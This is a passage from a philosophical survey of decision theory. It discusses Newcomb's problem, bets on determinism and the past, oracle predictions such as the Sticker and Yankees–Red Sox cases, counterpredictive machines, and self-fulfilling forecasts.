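Dorr's account avoids this result, since on his view the laws would have held whichever bet she made. But Gallow describes a bet that raises a similar problem for it. The agent is certain how the world began. Bet A pays $10 if it began that way and nothing otherwise, while bet B pays $1 if it began that way and $11 otherwise. If she takes bet A, she gets $10 but thinks that bet B would have paid $11, since the world would have begun differently. If she takes bet B, she gets $1 and thinks that bet A would have paid nothing, for the same reason. Either way, she thinks bet B is better by $1, even though she is certain that the world began in the way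 that makes bet A pay $10 and bet B pay $1.

Ahmed also describes a bet about the past that is closer to Newcomb's problem. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents it with an agent who is certain of determinism and is choosing whether to raise her arm or keep it down.

| | Yesterday's state of the world and the laws ruled out raising it | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
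| Keep it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Whatever the past was like, raising the arm pays $9 more than keeping it down. Yet everyone who raises an arm loses $1 and everyone who keeps it down wins $1, because the past and the laws of nature always rule out the act that the agent doesn't perform. Kment compares raising the arm to betting that you are not making that very bet. Elga, whom McNamara quotes, thinks that anyone convinced by the usual argument for taking two boxes is under some pressure to raise the arm too.

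The two cases differ in a way that may matter. If an agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and finds the million, the predictor has only made a mistake. But an agent who raised her arm and won $10 would have done something that the past and the laws of nature made impossible.

### Elga's challenge

Elga proved that if a Newcomb problem depends on the same theory as the bet, causal decision theorists cannot find a single way of supposing an act that gives the sensible answer to the bet and still recommends two boxes. Fusco (2023) sets out Elga's argument in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*.

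Let *T* be the deterministic theory, and let *H* be the claim that the world began in a way that, according to *T*, leads the agent to raise her hand. She faces two problems:

- In the bet, raising her hand wins a prize if *T* is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if *T* is false.
- In the Newcomb problem, she gets a million dollars if *H* is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

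Keeping her hand down in the Newcomb problem is the equivalent of taking both boxes. Write Up(…) for her probabilities when she supposes that she raises her hand and Down(…) for those when she supposes that she keeps it down. To bet on the theory, she needs

Up(*T*) > Down(not *T*).

To take the extra money however small it is compared with the million, she needs

Down(*H*) ≥ Up(*H*).

But if her hand is up and *T* is true, *H* must be true, so Up(*T*) ≤ Up(*H*). If her hand is down and *H* is true, *T* must be false, so Down(*H*) ≤ Down(not *T*). Putting these together,

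Up(*T*) ≤ Up(*H*) ≤ Down(*H*) ≤ Down(not *T*),

which contradicts what she needed for the bet.

In Elga's Newcomb problem, the agent's act follows from the theory and *H*, which describes the beginning of the world, and there is no predictor who could make a mistake. She therefore can't hold *H* fixed and suppose that she acts otherwise without giving up the theory. An ordinary forecast, however, is compatible with the theory whichever act she performs. She can suppose that she takes the other act, that the theory is true and that the forecast was the same, as long as she also supposes that the particles were arranged slightly differently. Elga's proof therefore shows that the instruction "hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause" can be impossible to follow, but not that we can't hold an ordinary prediction fixed.

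### Keeping the laws and the past separately

Gallow's solution is to apply that instruction to one fact at a time. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal graphs, setting the act and letting only its effects change. The agent's act doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so in a graph of the act, the miracle and her winnings, changing the act never produces a miracle. Her act doesn't influence how the world began either, so in a graph that has the world's beginning in place of the miracle, the beginning stays the same. Causal decision theory then recommends the sensible bet in both cases.

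On Gallow's theory, the miracle and the beginning can't both be in the same graph as the act. He requires that every combination of values in a graph be possible, and once we set "no miracle" and "same beginning", only one act is possible. This is why *Combining* fails on his theory. The requirement has a separate motivation. Suppose a die lands on 5, and a graph treats "it lands high" and "it lands odd" as separate causes of a win. We would then have to accept either that if it hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd, or that if it hadn't landed odd, it would still have landed high. Both seem false.

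A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it doesn't determine what would happen in a bet on the claim both that there are no miracles and that the world began in a certain way. He doubts that this is a counterexample to causal decision theory, because he finds it unclear which bet is best. He is also not sure that the combined claim is outside the agent's control. If you leave a coin untossed, you had no control over whether it landed heads, or over whether it landed tails. But you did control whether it landed neither way, since you could have tossed it.

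Elga's proof requires probabilities for such combinations of laws and past, so Gallow can presumably resist it by refusing to assign them. He can also hold an ordinary forecast fixed, since the choice doesn't influence it and the forecast alone doesn't make any choice impossible.

### Judging only what is possible

Kment thinks Lewis mistakenly gives weight to worlds that the agent has already ruled out. If she is certain of some fact that her decision doesn't affect, she should stay certain of it whichever act she supposes she performs. If there is no backward causation, the facts her decision doesn't affect (the *unaffected facts*) include the laws and the whole past. If they settle her choice, only one act is compatible with them all, and she doesn't know which. Kment thinks the agent should judge each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts.

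In the raised-arm case, this assumption means that the past and the laws didn't rule out raising her arm, so she loses $1 if she raises it. By the same reasoning, she wins $1 if she keeps it down, so she should keep it down.

The rule combines evidential and causal decision theory. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice, then "taking one box is possible" tells her just what "I take one box" does, so she should treat her act as evidence. If she is certain that they leave both acts open, she should hold the prediction fixed. If she is unsure, the utility of an act *A* is

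*U*(*A*) = *d* × (evidential value) + (1 − *d*) × (causal value),

where *d* is her probability that the facts settle her choice, given that they leave *A* possible. She works out the evidential value on the assumption that they settle it and the causal value on the assumption that they don't.

Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time and an agent is equally likely to choose either act. If she is certain that the facts settle her choice, the values are the familiar $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If she is certain that they don't, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Kment considers an agent who becomes convinced that the facts make one of the acts 99% likely, then 99.9% likely, and so on. The values stay at $500,000 and $501,000 and jump only when she comes to believe that the facts completely settle her choice. He replies that the jump is unsurprising because her confidence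 that the box is full, given that one-boxing is possible, also jumps from 50% to 99%. This explains the jump, but someone who finds it implausible may still see it as a reason to reject the rule.

In practice, the causal part of the rule may hardly ever determine what the agent should do. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the unaffected facts settle her choice, and that the predictor is equally accurate either way. If they settle it, each act has a 50% chance of being the one they settle on, so *d* is about 0.5%. Taking one box is then worth about $502,500 and taking both about $498,500. She should take one box unless she thinks the chance that her choice is settled is below about 0.2%, and few people could be so sure that determinism is false.

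Under Kment's rule, an agent should also sometimes bet against a theory that she thinks is probably true. In one of his cases, she must assert or deny a deterministic theory and cares only about saying something true. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the theory is true and settles that she will deny it, a 10% chance that it is true and settles that she will assert it, and a 30% chance that it is false and leaves her choice open. She can assert it only in the last two situations, and given that one of them holds, the theory has a 25% chance of being true. She can deny it only in the first and third, and given that one of those holds, the theory has a 33% chance of being false. Kment concludes that she should deny the theory even though she is 70% sure of it, and he finds this plausible on reflection.

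Kment describes a smaller change to causal decision theory, made by Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson. Their law-abiding agent ignores an outcome when she is certain that getting it by a given act would break the laws. In the arm case, she ignores the outcome where she raises her arm and wins $10 and the one where she keeps it down and loses $10, so she keeps it down. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, taking both boxes and finding the million would break no law, so she ignores no outcomes, holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes.

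Sandgren and Williamson acknowledge that this change doesn't help with the bet on the theory, but they suggest two additions that would. One is to let the supposed world keep both our laws and our past even when these rule out the supposed act, which makes that world impossible. The other is to deny that the bet is a genuine decision, because what each bet would pay depends on which one the agent makes.

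Kment answers with a bet that neither addition can handle. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails. If the agent raises her arm, she wins $1 if the past and the laws ruled out raising it *or* the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if they ruled out raising it *and* the coin landed tails. She is certain that determinism is true, so she expects people who raise an arm to win 40% of the time and people who keep it down to win 60% of the time. But no law prevents either act from winning, so the law-abiding agent doesn't ignore any outcome. If *p* is her credence that the past ruled out raising her arm, she values raising it at 0.6*p* + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6*p*, so she raises it.

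Joyce proposes ignoring a deterministic theory when deciding, because if it is true, one of the acts is impossible and the agent has no real choice. Kment objects with the example of an agent who is almost certain that determinism is true. If it is true, she wins $1,000,000 by betting on it and loses $1,000,000 by betting against it. If it is false, she gets nothing by betting on it and $1 by betting against it. On Joyce's reasoning, she should bet against it to get the $1.

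### Different credences or different suppositions?

Fusco accepts Elga's proof but denies that it shows a fault in causal decision theory. The proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. Fusco argues that learning what the prizes are can change how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act, and therefore her beliefs about the past.

She illustrates this with someone who lives in Hoboken and is 75% sure that she will stay there tonight. An almost infallible predictor has left $10 for her in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go there. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans towards staying. This makes her surer that the money is in Hoboken, until she is certain that she will stay and that the money is there. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected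 her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever he expected. Going always pays $5 more, so she goes, and becomes certain that he expected her to. She starts both problems with the same credences but ends with different ones.

Likewise, Fusco's agent becomes confident of *H* when she bets on the theory and confident that *H* is false when she takes the extra $1,000. If she faced both problems at once, her combined winnings would define a new problem, which would be a Newcomb problem only if the extra sum was larger than the prize for the bet. Causal decision theory would therefore not have to recommend that she keep her hand down.

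However, a change in credences doesn't seem enough. If she supposes acts in Lewis's way, betting against the theory is at least as good *whatever* her credences are, because the bets differ only in cases where the theory is false. If she instead keeps the theory and lets the past change, raising her hand always looks like a way to get the million while she is confident of the theory. To act as she should in both problems, Fusco's agent would also have to suppose acts differently in each. Fusco deliberately says little about how supposing works.

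McNamara does offer a way of supposing acts that varies from one problem to another. He thinks that context makes some question important and that we hold its answer fixed unless the act causally affects it. In the bet on the theory, the question is whether the theory is true. In Newcomb's problem, it is how much money is in the closed box. The exception matters in cases like this one: if a man offers to "protect" your car for $10 and smashes the windscreens of people who refuse, you shouldn't hold fixed whether he will smash yours, because that depends on whether you pay.

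The proviso also rules out holding fixed whether the predictor is right, since that depends partly on the act. McNamara's approach is less straightforward in Ahmed's bet on the past, because holding fixed what the past was like favours raising the arm, while holding fixed whether the deterministic theory is true favours keeping it down. McNamara thinks keeping it down is clearly right, and extends his approach to deal with the conflict.

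### Counterfactuals for control and for evidence

Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, argues that accounts like Lewis's go wrong because they use one relation for two purposes. We use some counterfactuals to work out what we can control and others to reason about evidence, and she doesn't expect a single analysis to fit both.

Her own method is meant for reasoning about evidence. To find out what would have happened if some event had occurred, we go back to the latest time when the event had a reasonable chance of occurring and of not occurring, ideally about 50% each. We then ask how likely various outcomes were, given the event and the relevant facts up to that time. Suppose your friend Clare meets you at a café. If she hadn't, you would probably have received a message explaining why. We reach this conclusion by going back to a time when some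 mishap might well have delayed her. If we instead kept the past the same for as long as possible, we might imagine that she reached the door and inexplicably swerved past it. Her method needs no miracles, and it uses probabilities even if the laws are deterministic.

In Newcomb's problem, this means the prediction would probably have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Once a 99% accurate predictor has made her forecast, one act has a probability of about 99% and the other about 1%. So if the forecast is among the relevant facts, we have to start from a time before she made it. Starting from that time, an agent who takes both boxes will probably find the closed box empty. This resembles Horgan's backtracking resolution, but on Fernandes's view it doesn't follow that the agent controls what is in the box. Two-boxers can accept that taking both boxes is evidence that the closed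 box is empty, and still hold the prediction fixed when they ask what the agent controls.

### Would her reasons have been different?

A similar problem arises about the agent's own mind, whether or not the laws are deterministic. Suppose she has every reason to choose one act and does so. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz, who accepts causal decision theory and takes both boxes, asks what would have happened if she had chosen the other. Either she would have had different beliefs and desires, or she would have acted against the ones she has.

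Suppose first that the agent's beliefs and desires would have been different. Someone who is afraid of heights sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she had gone to the edge, she presumably wouldn't have been afraid, and she may well prefer standing there unafraid to staying away in fear. Decision theory would then imply that she should go, as if walking there could remove her fear. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If he had accepted, he would presumably have believed that he would finish, perhaps because he had a stronger sense of duty. He probably would then have finished, so the theory wrongly implies that he should accept. Also, whatever anyone had chosen would have been the best choice given the beliefs and desires they would then have had, although people can surely choose badly.

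If we keep her beliefs and desires as they are, she walks towards the edge because of some glitch in her brain. She would then be puzzled and alarmed, turn round at once and perhaps see a doctor. When we ask how good it would be to go to the edge, we aren't asking about that case. Schwarz adds that giving each possibility some probability only combines their problems.

A commenter on the essay suggested that we make certain assumptions when we suppose an act. If you had worn a pink shirt today, an inattentive colleague wouldn't have noticed, because we imagine that you put it on this morning, not that the shirt you have on suddenly turned pink. Similarly, we could assume that people act for reasons that continue to motivate them, so the woman at the cliff wouldn't turn round. Schwarz replied that she may have no reason to go there. If someone asked her why she was going, it is hard to see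 what she could say. He added that some of these assumptions, like the one about the shirt, allow the past to differ from what it was and may be out of place in decision theory.

If the agent had chosen otherwise, whether the prediction would have matched her choice depends on when her reasons would have changed. Suppose she has been a committed two-boxer for years. If taking one box would have required her to have been a one-boxer all along, the predictor would probably have noticed, and the closed box would have been full. But if she would have changed her mind only after the predictor had finished, the prediction would have been the same.

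If her reasons would have been the same, the forecast would have been too, and she would have taken one box by accident. This matters little in Newcomb's problem, since a box contains the same amount of money whether someone takes it on purpose or by accident. In cases like the cliff and the review, an act's results depend on why the agent does it, so we can learn little about what would have happened if she had chosen the act by considering what would have happened if she had done it by accident.

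## When the agent is told the prediction

Sometimes the agent learns the prediction before she chooses. If the closed box has glass walls, she can infer the prediction from what is inside, and in Bomb she reads it in a note. She then has to decide how far to rely on the prediction, because it may hold only for the choice she is going to make, or it may hold for every choice she considers.

The distinction doesn't matter when her choice doesn't affect what is predicted. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle who can see the future tells her that it will land tails. Buying the ticket doesn't affect the coin. Gallow concludes that she should turn the ticket down, since it would lose if she bought it. Cases where her choice helps make the prediction true or false are harder.

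### A sticker on a present

In a case Gallow calls Sticker, it is Christmas Eve, and there is a present for you and a present for your sister under the tree. One contains a toy you both want and the other contains coal, but you don't know which is which. You are about to put a sticker on one of them, which won't affect who gets what. Before you do, an oracle tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

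Suppose you put the sticker on your own present, and the toy is indeed inside. What would have happened if you had put it on your sister's? If we hold fixed what the oracle said, she would still have told you that the present with the sticker contains the toy. She tells the truth, so Santa must have given the toy to your sister. If we instead hold fixed what is in the presents, your sister's would still have contained coal, and the oracle would have said that the present with the sticker contains coal.

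Gallow keeps the presents as they are and lets the oracle's words change, even though she spoke before you acted and we usually hold the past fixed. Your future act causes her to know what you will do, so your choice is one of the causes of her words. If her words influence you, your choice is also one of its own causes. Gallow points out that we can't hold all the causes of your choice fixed while we vary the choice.

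| Actual situation | Oracle's words if you put the sticker on your present | Oracle's words if you put it on your sister's | What you get in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in yours, sticker on yours | "toy" | "coal" | Toy |
| Toy in yours, sticker on hers | "toy" | "coal" | Toy |
| Coal in yours, sticker on yours | "coal" | "toy" | Coal |
| Coal in yours, sticker on hers | "coal" | "toy" | Coal |

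Let the toy be worth 100 to you and the coal nothing, and suppose that you first thought the four situations equally likely. The standard formula for causal decision theory starts from what you believe after hearing the oracle. She said "toy", which leaves only the first and last rows, each with a probability of one half. You then suppose each act in turn, and each is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

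You therefore have no reason to prefer either act.

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock proposed amending the standard formula for decisions of this kind. As Gallow describes the amendment, you first suppose the act and then take in what the oracle said. If you suppose that you put the sticker on your own present, it is at first equally likely to contain the toy or the coal. You then learn from the oracle that it contains the toy, so the act is worth 100. If you suppose that you put the sticker on your sister's present, you learn that hers contains the toy, so the act is worth 0. Hitchcock's formula makes the prediction hold for both acts, while the standard formula uses it only as evidence about the act you will actually perform.

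Gallow objects with the onlooker test he used for Lefty and Righty. Suppose your sister is deciding. Your having the toy is worth $100 to her, but putting the sticker on your present costs $90. On Hitchcock's formula, she should pay, but anyone who had seen the toy in your present would know she was wasting her money.

Gallow mentions someone who puts the sticker on her own present if the oracle says "toy" and on her sister's if the oracle says "coal". Either announcement would come true if her own present contains the toy, but neither would if it contains coal. An oracle who never speaks falsely can therefore speak to her only when the toy is already hers. Everyone who behaves like this and hears an announcement gets the toy, so the method seems to work, but those who were given coal never hear from the oracle.

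### Yankees and Red Sox

Treating a prediction as true of every option can cost money. In a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, which Joe Carlsmith presents in *Can you control the past?*, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and an agent must bet on one of the two teams. The payoffs, say in dollars, are:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
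| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses the same amount. Before each game, however, an oracle tells the agent whether she will win her bet, without saying which team will win. We can rearrange the same payoffs to fit what she hears:

| | She wins her bet | She loses her bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
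| Bet on the Red Sox | 2 | −1 |

If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet costs her $2. Evidential decision theory therefore seems to recommend betting on the Red Sox every time, and she loses nine bets out of ten by doing so.

Carlsmith doubts this is a good objection to the theory, because he thinks the agent's reasoning never reaches a stable choice. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox. But if she bets on the Red Sox and loses, the Yankees must win, so she should bet on the Yankees. She would then win, which the oracle has ruled out, so she goes back to the Red Sox.

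An evidential decision theorist doesn't have to accept every step of this reasoning. The step from "the Yankees will win" to "I should bet on the Yankees" holds the result of the game fixed and varies the bet, which is how a causal decision theorist reasons. The agent could instead compare the two losses and bet on the Red Sox. She would do better to choose a policy before hearing the prediction, because always betting on the Yankees has the higher average payoff.

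Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that the mistake is instead to apply the prediction to a bet the agent won't make. If the Yankees are going to win and the agent will bet on them after hearing the prediction, the oracle can safely tell her that she will win her bet. She would lose if she bet on the Red Sox, but the oracle doesn't need to know that, because its prediction is only about the bet she will make.

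What the oracle can truthfully announce depends on how the agent responds:

| Agent | Yankees are going to win | Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Bets on the Yankees if told she will win, and on the Red Sox if told she will lose | Either | Neither |
| Bets on the Red Sox if told she will win, and on the Yankees if told she will lose | Neither | Either |

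Leong gives the last agent as an example of someone to whom the oracle can make no true announcement when the Yankees are going to win, even if it knows the result of the game and everything about the agent.

### Does the prediction hold for other options?

Leong holds that a prediction has to be true only in the world that actually occurs. He thinks this weakens the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxers assume that the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent did. The oracle at the baseball game would have told a different sort of bettor something else, so we can't assume that the past is the same for every option. He admits that he has shown this only for predictions that the agent hears.

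A two-boxer can accept that the oracle says different things to different bettors. It doesn't follow that the oracle would have said something different to *this* bettor if the bettor had changed her mind at the last moment. If the oracle had based the prediction on the bettor's habits, the prediction would have been the same, and wrong. Gallow, who defends causal decision theory, accepts that in Sticker the oracle would have said something different if the bettor had chosen differently, but only because the future act causes the oracle's words.

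Replying to Leong in the discussion of the post, Vladimir Nesov first suggested that a prediction has to hold in the world where the oracle delivers it, even if that world never comes about. Suppose an oracle charges a large fee after every prediction, and nobody can refuse to pay. It would be best to be someone who would make any prediction false after hearing it. The oracle could then never deliver a prediction, and so could never charge for one. This requires a plan for responding to predictions that you will never hear.

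Nesov also saw a problem for an agent who has heard a prediction and is still deciding. The prediction must hold for the option she will take, but she doesn't know which option that is. If she knew which options it would fail for, she could choose one of them and prove the oracle wrong. If she doesn't know, it is unclear how she can use the prediction to compare her options.

His solution is to stipulate that the prediction is right for every option she considers. She already imagines making a different choice in each, although her way of deciding will lead to only one of them. Supposing that the prediction is right each time is no worse, and it will in fact be right about the option she takes. He compares this to an oracle who announces that the world will follow the laws of physics. If the laws settle what the agent does, every other option conflicts with them, yet we still want to imagine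 physics working in those cases. Leong answered that this might be a reasonable way to settle a vague question, although nothing in the original problem requires it.

Nesov's stipulation makes each option consistent on its own, but it causes trouble when we compare them. At the baseball game, an agent who has heard that she will win compares a world where she bets on the Red Sox and they win with one where she bets on the Yankees and they win. She chooses the $2 over the $1 as if her bet could decide the game. In Sticker, the stipulation gives Hitchcock's values of 100 and 0, as if the sticker could move the toy.

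### Being told your own choice

The agent can't apply the stipulation when the oracle announces the choice itself. Suppose you may take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. If you imagine taking the $100, you can't also imagine the prediction is true. Hitchcock's formula would require you to suppose that you take the $100 and then update on the fact that you take the $1, which leaves no possibilities to average over.

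Gallow advises you to take the $100. As you come to favour it, you should become less confident that the oracle spoke truly or that you remember her words correctly. If she did know what you would do, you will take the $1 and choose badly, having known in advance that you would. Gallow compares this to ordinary weakness of will. He concludes that an agent shouldn't always take a prediction for granted while she deliberates, since her own deliberation can be evidence against it. *Can you control the past?* makes a similar point about infallible predictions. If you hear one about your own act, either you will act as predicted or the prediction wasn't infallible.

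A prediction can also be about an effect of the choice. Gallow discusses a case from the philosopher Stern, in which smoking causes cancer by blackening people's lungs, and almost nothing else blackens them. An oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well enjoy a cigarette, since your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow replies that you know only that they *will* blacken. If you smoke, the smoking blackens them, and they would have stayed healthy if you hadn't smoked.

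Gallow's next case is harder to decide. You must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. An oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

If this holds for whichever coin you might flip, the black one would lose you $90, so you should flip the white. But suppose you do flip the white coin. The oracle was then talking about that flip, and she told you nothing about how the black coin would have landed. Flipping it would have been worth ⅔ × 90 − ⅓ × 90 = $30 on average. If *c* is your credence that you will flip the black coin, its utility on the standard formula is

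−90*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 − 120*c*,

while the white coin is worth 0. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the black coin if *c* is below 25% and the white coin if *c* is above it. As soon as you become confident that you will follow its advice, the advice changes. Gallow thinks this instability is a fault in the theory, but not one that comes from foreknowledge, since ordinary predictions can cause it too. He also thinks the theory gets something right here. Whichever coin you flip, the other would have been the better choice.

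### Machines that do the opposite

An agent can prove any oracle wrong by always doing the opposite of the prediction she hears, and so can a simple machine. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light the box will turn on, it turns on the other one.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. In a deterministic universe, it could calculate everything that would happen. But if it had to feed its prediction to the box, the prediction would be false, so the box may seem to refute determinism.

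Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that determinism allows for a box that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. The box is a deterministic machine, and a short computer program could do the same thing. It rules out only a predictor *inside* the universe that always gets the future right and always reveals its predictions to such machines, and determinism doesn't imply that such a predictor could exist.

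Part of her explanation is that a predictor can't know about every event that might affect the outcome. Even in a deterministic universe, an incomplete list of past events doesn't settle what happens later, because something missing from the list might interfere. According to relativity, no signal travels faster than light, so a predictor can't complete the list in time. For example, if a flash of light from a distant star will reach the box in ten seconds, nobody beside the box can yet know about it.

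This doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, though. We can predict what the box will do when *somebody else* feeds it a prediction, without knowing anything about distant stars. Dorst makes a related objection to explanations that rely on small measurement errors. These errors grow over time, but the box may respond so soon and so reliably that they never make a difference.

The other part of Ismael's explanation works better. A predictor that must reveal its prediction to the box has to know what it will predict before it can work out what the box will do. Whichever colour it predicts, the box will turn on the other. She compares this to asking an oracle with a display, "Is the answer that is about to appear 'no'?" The display can't answer correctly, but somebody watching it could. Likewise, a predictor that keeps its prediction secret can predict the box correctly.

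Dorst accepts that the box and a perfect predictor can't meet in this way without one of them failing, but he wants to know why. He prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in 2016 and later abandoned, based on the view that laws of nature are just patterns in the whole history of the world. On that view, what the laws are depends partly on what the box will do, so a predictor can't know them all beforehand. He concedes that there may be nothing to explain beyond the contradiction itself. The contradiction alone shows that we can know exactly how an agent would respond to each prediction even when none would come true.

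Ismael also describes the opposite kind of question. If we ask the oracle "What answer is about to appear?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks a decision is like this for the person making it, because whatever the person decides, she can't be wrong about what it is. This is why a person who hears a prediction of her decision can still decide otherwise, even in a deterministic world.

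### Forecasts that come true once people hear them

Most audiences don't simply do the opposite of what is predicted, as the box does. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them would change the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that this doesn't follow. Forecasters can allow for people's reaction by looking for a self-consistent prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines a self-consistent probability forecast as one that equals what the expert believes, given that she has made that forecast.

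Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections. In an invented example, a candidate will get 0.60 of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast that she will get *p* makes some of her supporters complacent and others anxious, and her share becomes 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 0.516 |
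| 0.50 | 0.50 |

Publishing 0.60, the correct answer on the no-prediction reading, makes the candidate lose. Publishing 0.46 instead would also be wrong, because 0.46 is the response to a forecast of 0.60. A forecast *p* comes true only if *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, and the only solution is 0.50.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the general argument. Let *R*(*p*) be the share that results from publishing the forecast *p*, and suppose that *R* is *continuous*, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Both the forecast and the result lie between 0 and 1, so the difference *R*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. Since the difference can't jump, it must equal zero at some *p* from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. In the illustration, the difference falls from 0.7 to −0.7 and passes through zero at *p* = 0.50.

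The forecaster can't find that point from the argument alone. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose only half the voters in the illustration pay attention, and those who do are otherwise like the rest. The share is then 0.65 − 0.2*p*. Publishing 0.50 now produces 0.55, and the forecast that comes true is about 0.54.

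Palacio-Vera thinks forecasters may sometimes not need to know how far people believe them. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers joining a run on a bank are trackers. In his model, people also revise their expectations after mistakes. If enough of them are hermits, forecasters who could make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one without that knowledge.

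Economists have disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that at least one exists in most cases where a public prediction would defeat itself. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless the forecast uses only a very narrow range of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

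There can also be too many self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a treatment's chance of working always equals the published forecast, because doctors put in more effort when they expect success. Every forecast is then self-consistent. If doctors read 50% for every patient, half the patients recover, so the forecast is correct but doesn't help anyone tell which half. If they read 100%, everyone recovers, and the forecast is right about each patient. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can match the resulting frequencies perfectly and still be no more accurate about individual cases than the worst available forecast.

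### Why a yes-or-no choice is different

Votes come in whole numbers, so an election isn't perfectly continuous either. Suppose there are 1,001 voters in the illustration, and we round the result to the nearest vote. If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 500 votes, the candidate gets 501, and if the forecast is 501, she gets 500. No whole-number forecast comes true, but the forecaster can get within one vote.

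When there is only one voter, a forecast that is off by one vote is completely wrong. Likewise, a forecast of whether an agent will take one box or two can't be only slightly wrong. Let *p* be 1 if the forecast is that she will take one box and 0 if it is that she will take both. For a contrarian, *R*(0) = 1 and *R*(1) = 0. The response jumps between these values without taking any in between, so the argument from continuity doesn't apply.

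Forecasting a probability may help, but only if the agent's response is a matter of chance. Suppose her chance of taking one box is 1 − *p* when she hears that the chance is *p*. This response is continuous, and a forecast of 50% is correct. But if she always takes one box after a forecast below 50% and both after any other forecast, her chance of taking one box is 0% or 100%, and no forecast matches it.

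The forecaster could also randomise, by tossing a coin to decide whether to tell this second agent that her chance of taking one box is 49% or 51%. The agent takes one box after hearing 49% and both after hearing 51%, so over many rounds she takes one box about half the time, and the average forecast is 50%. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can be right on average however abruptly people's choices change with the forecast, and that a forecaster can learn to make them from data. They can also pass many checks on particular groups of people. But the agent hears only one forecast at a time, and when she hears 49%, she is certain to take one box.
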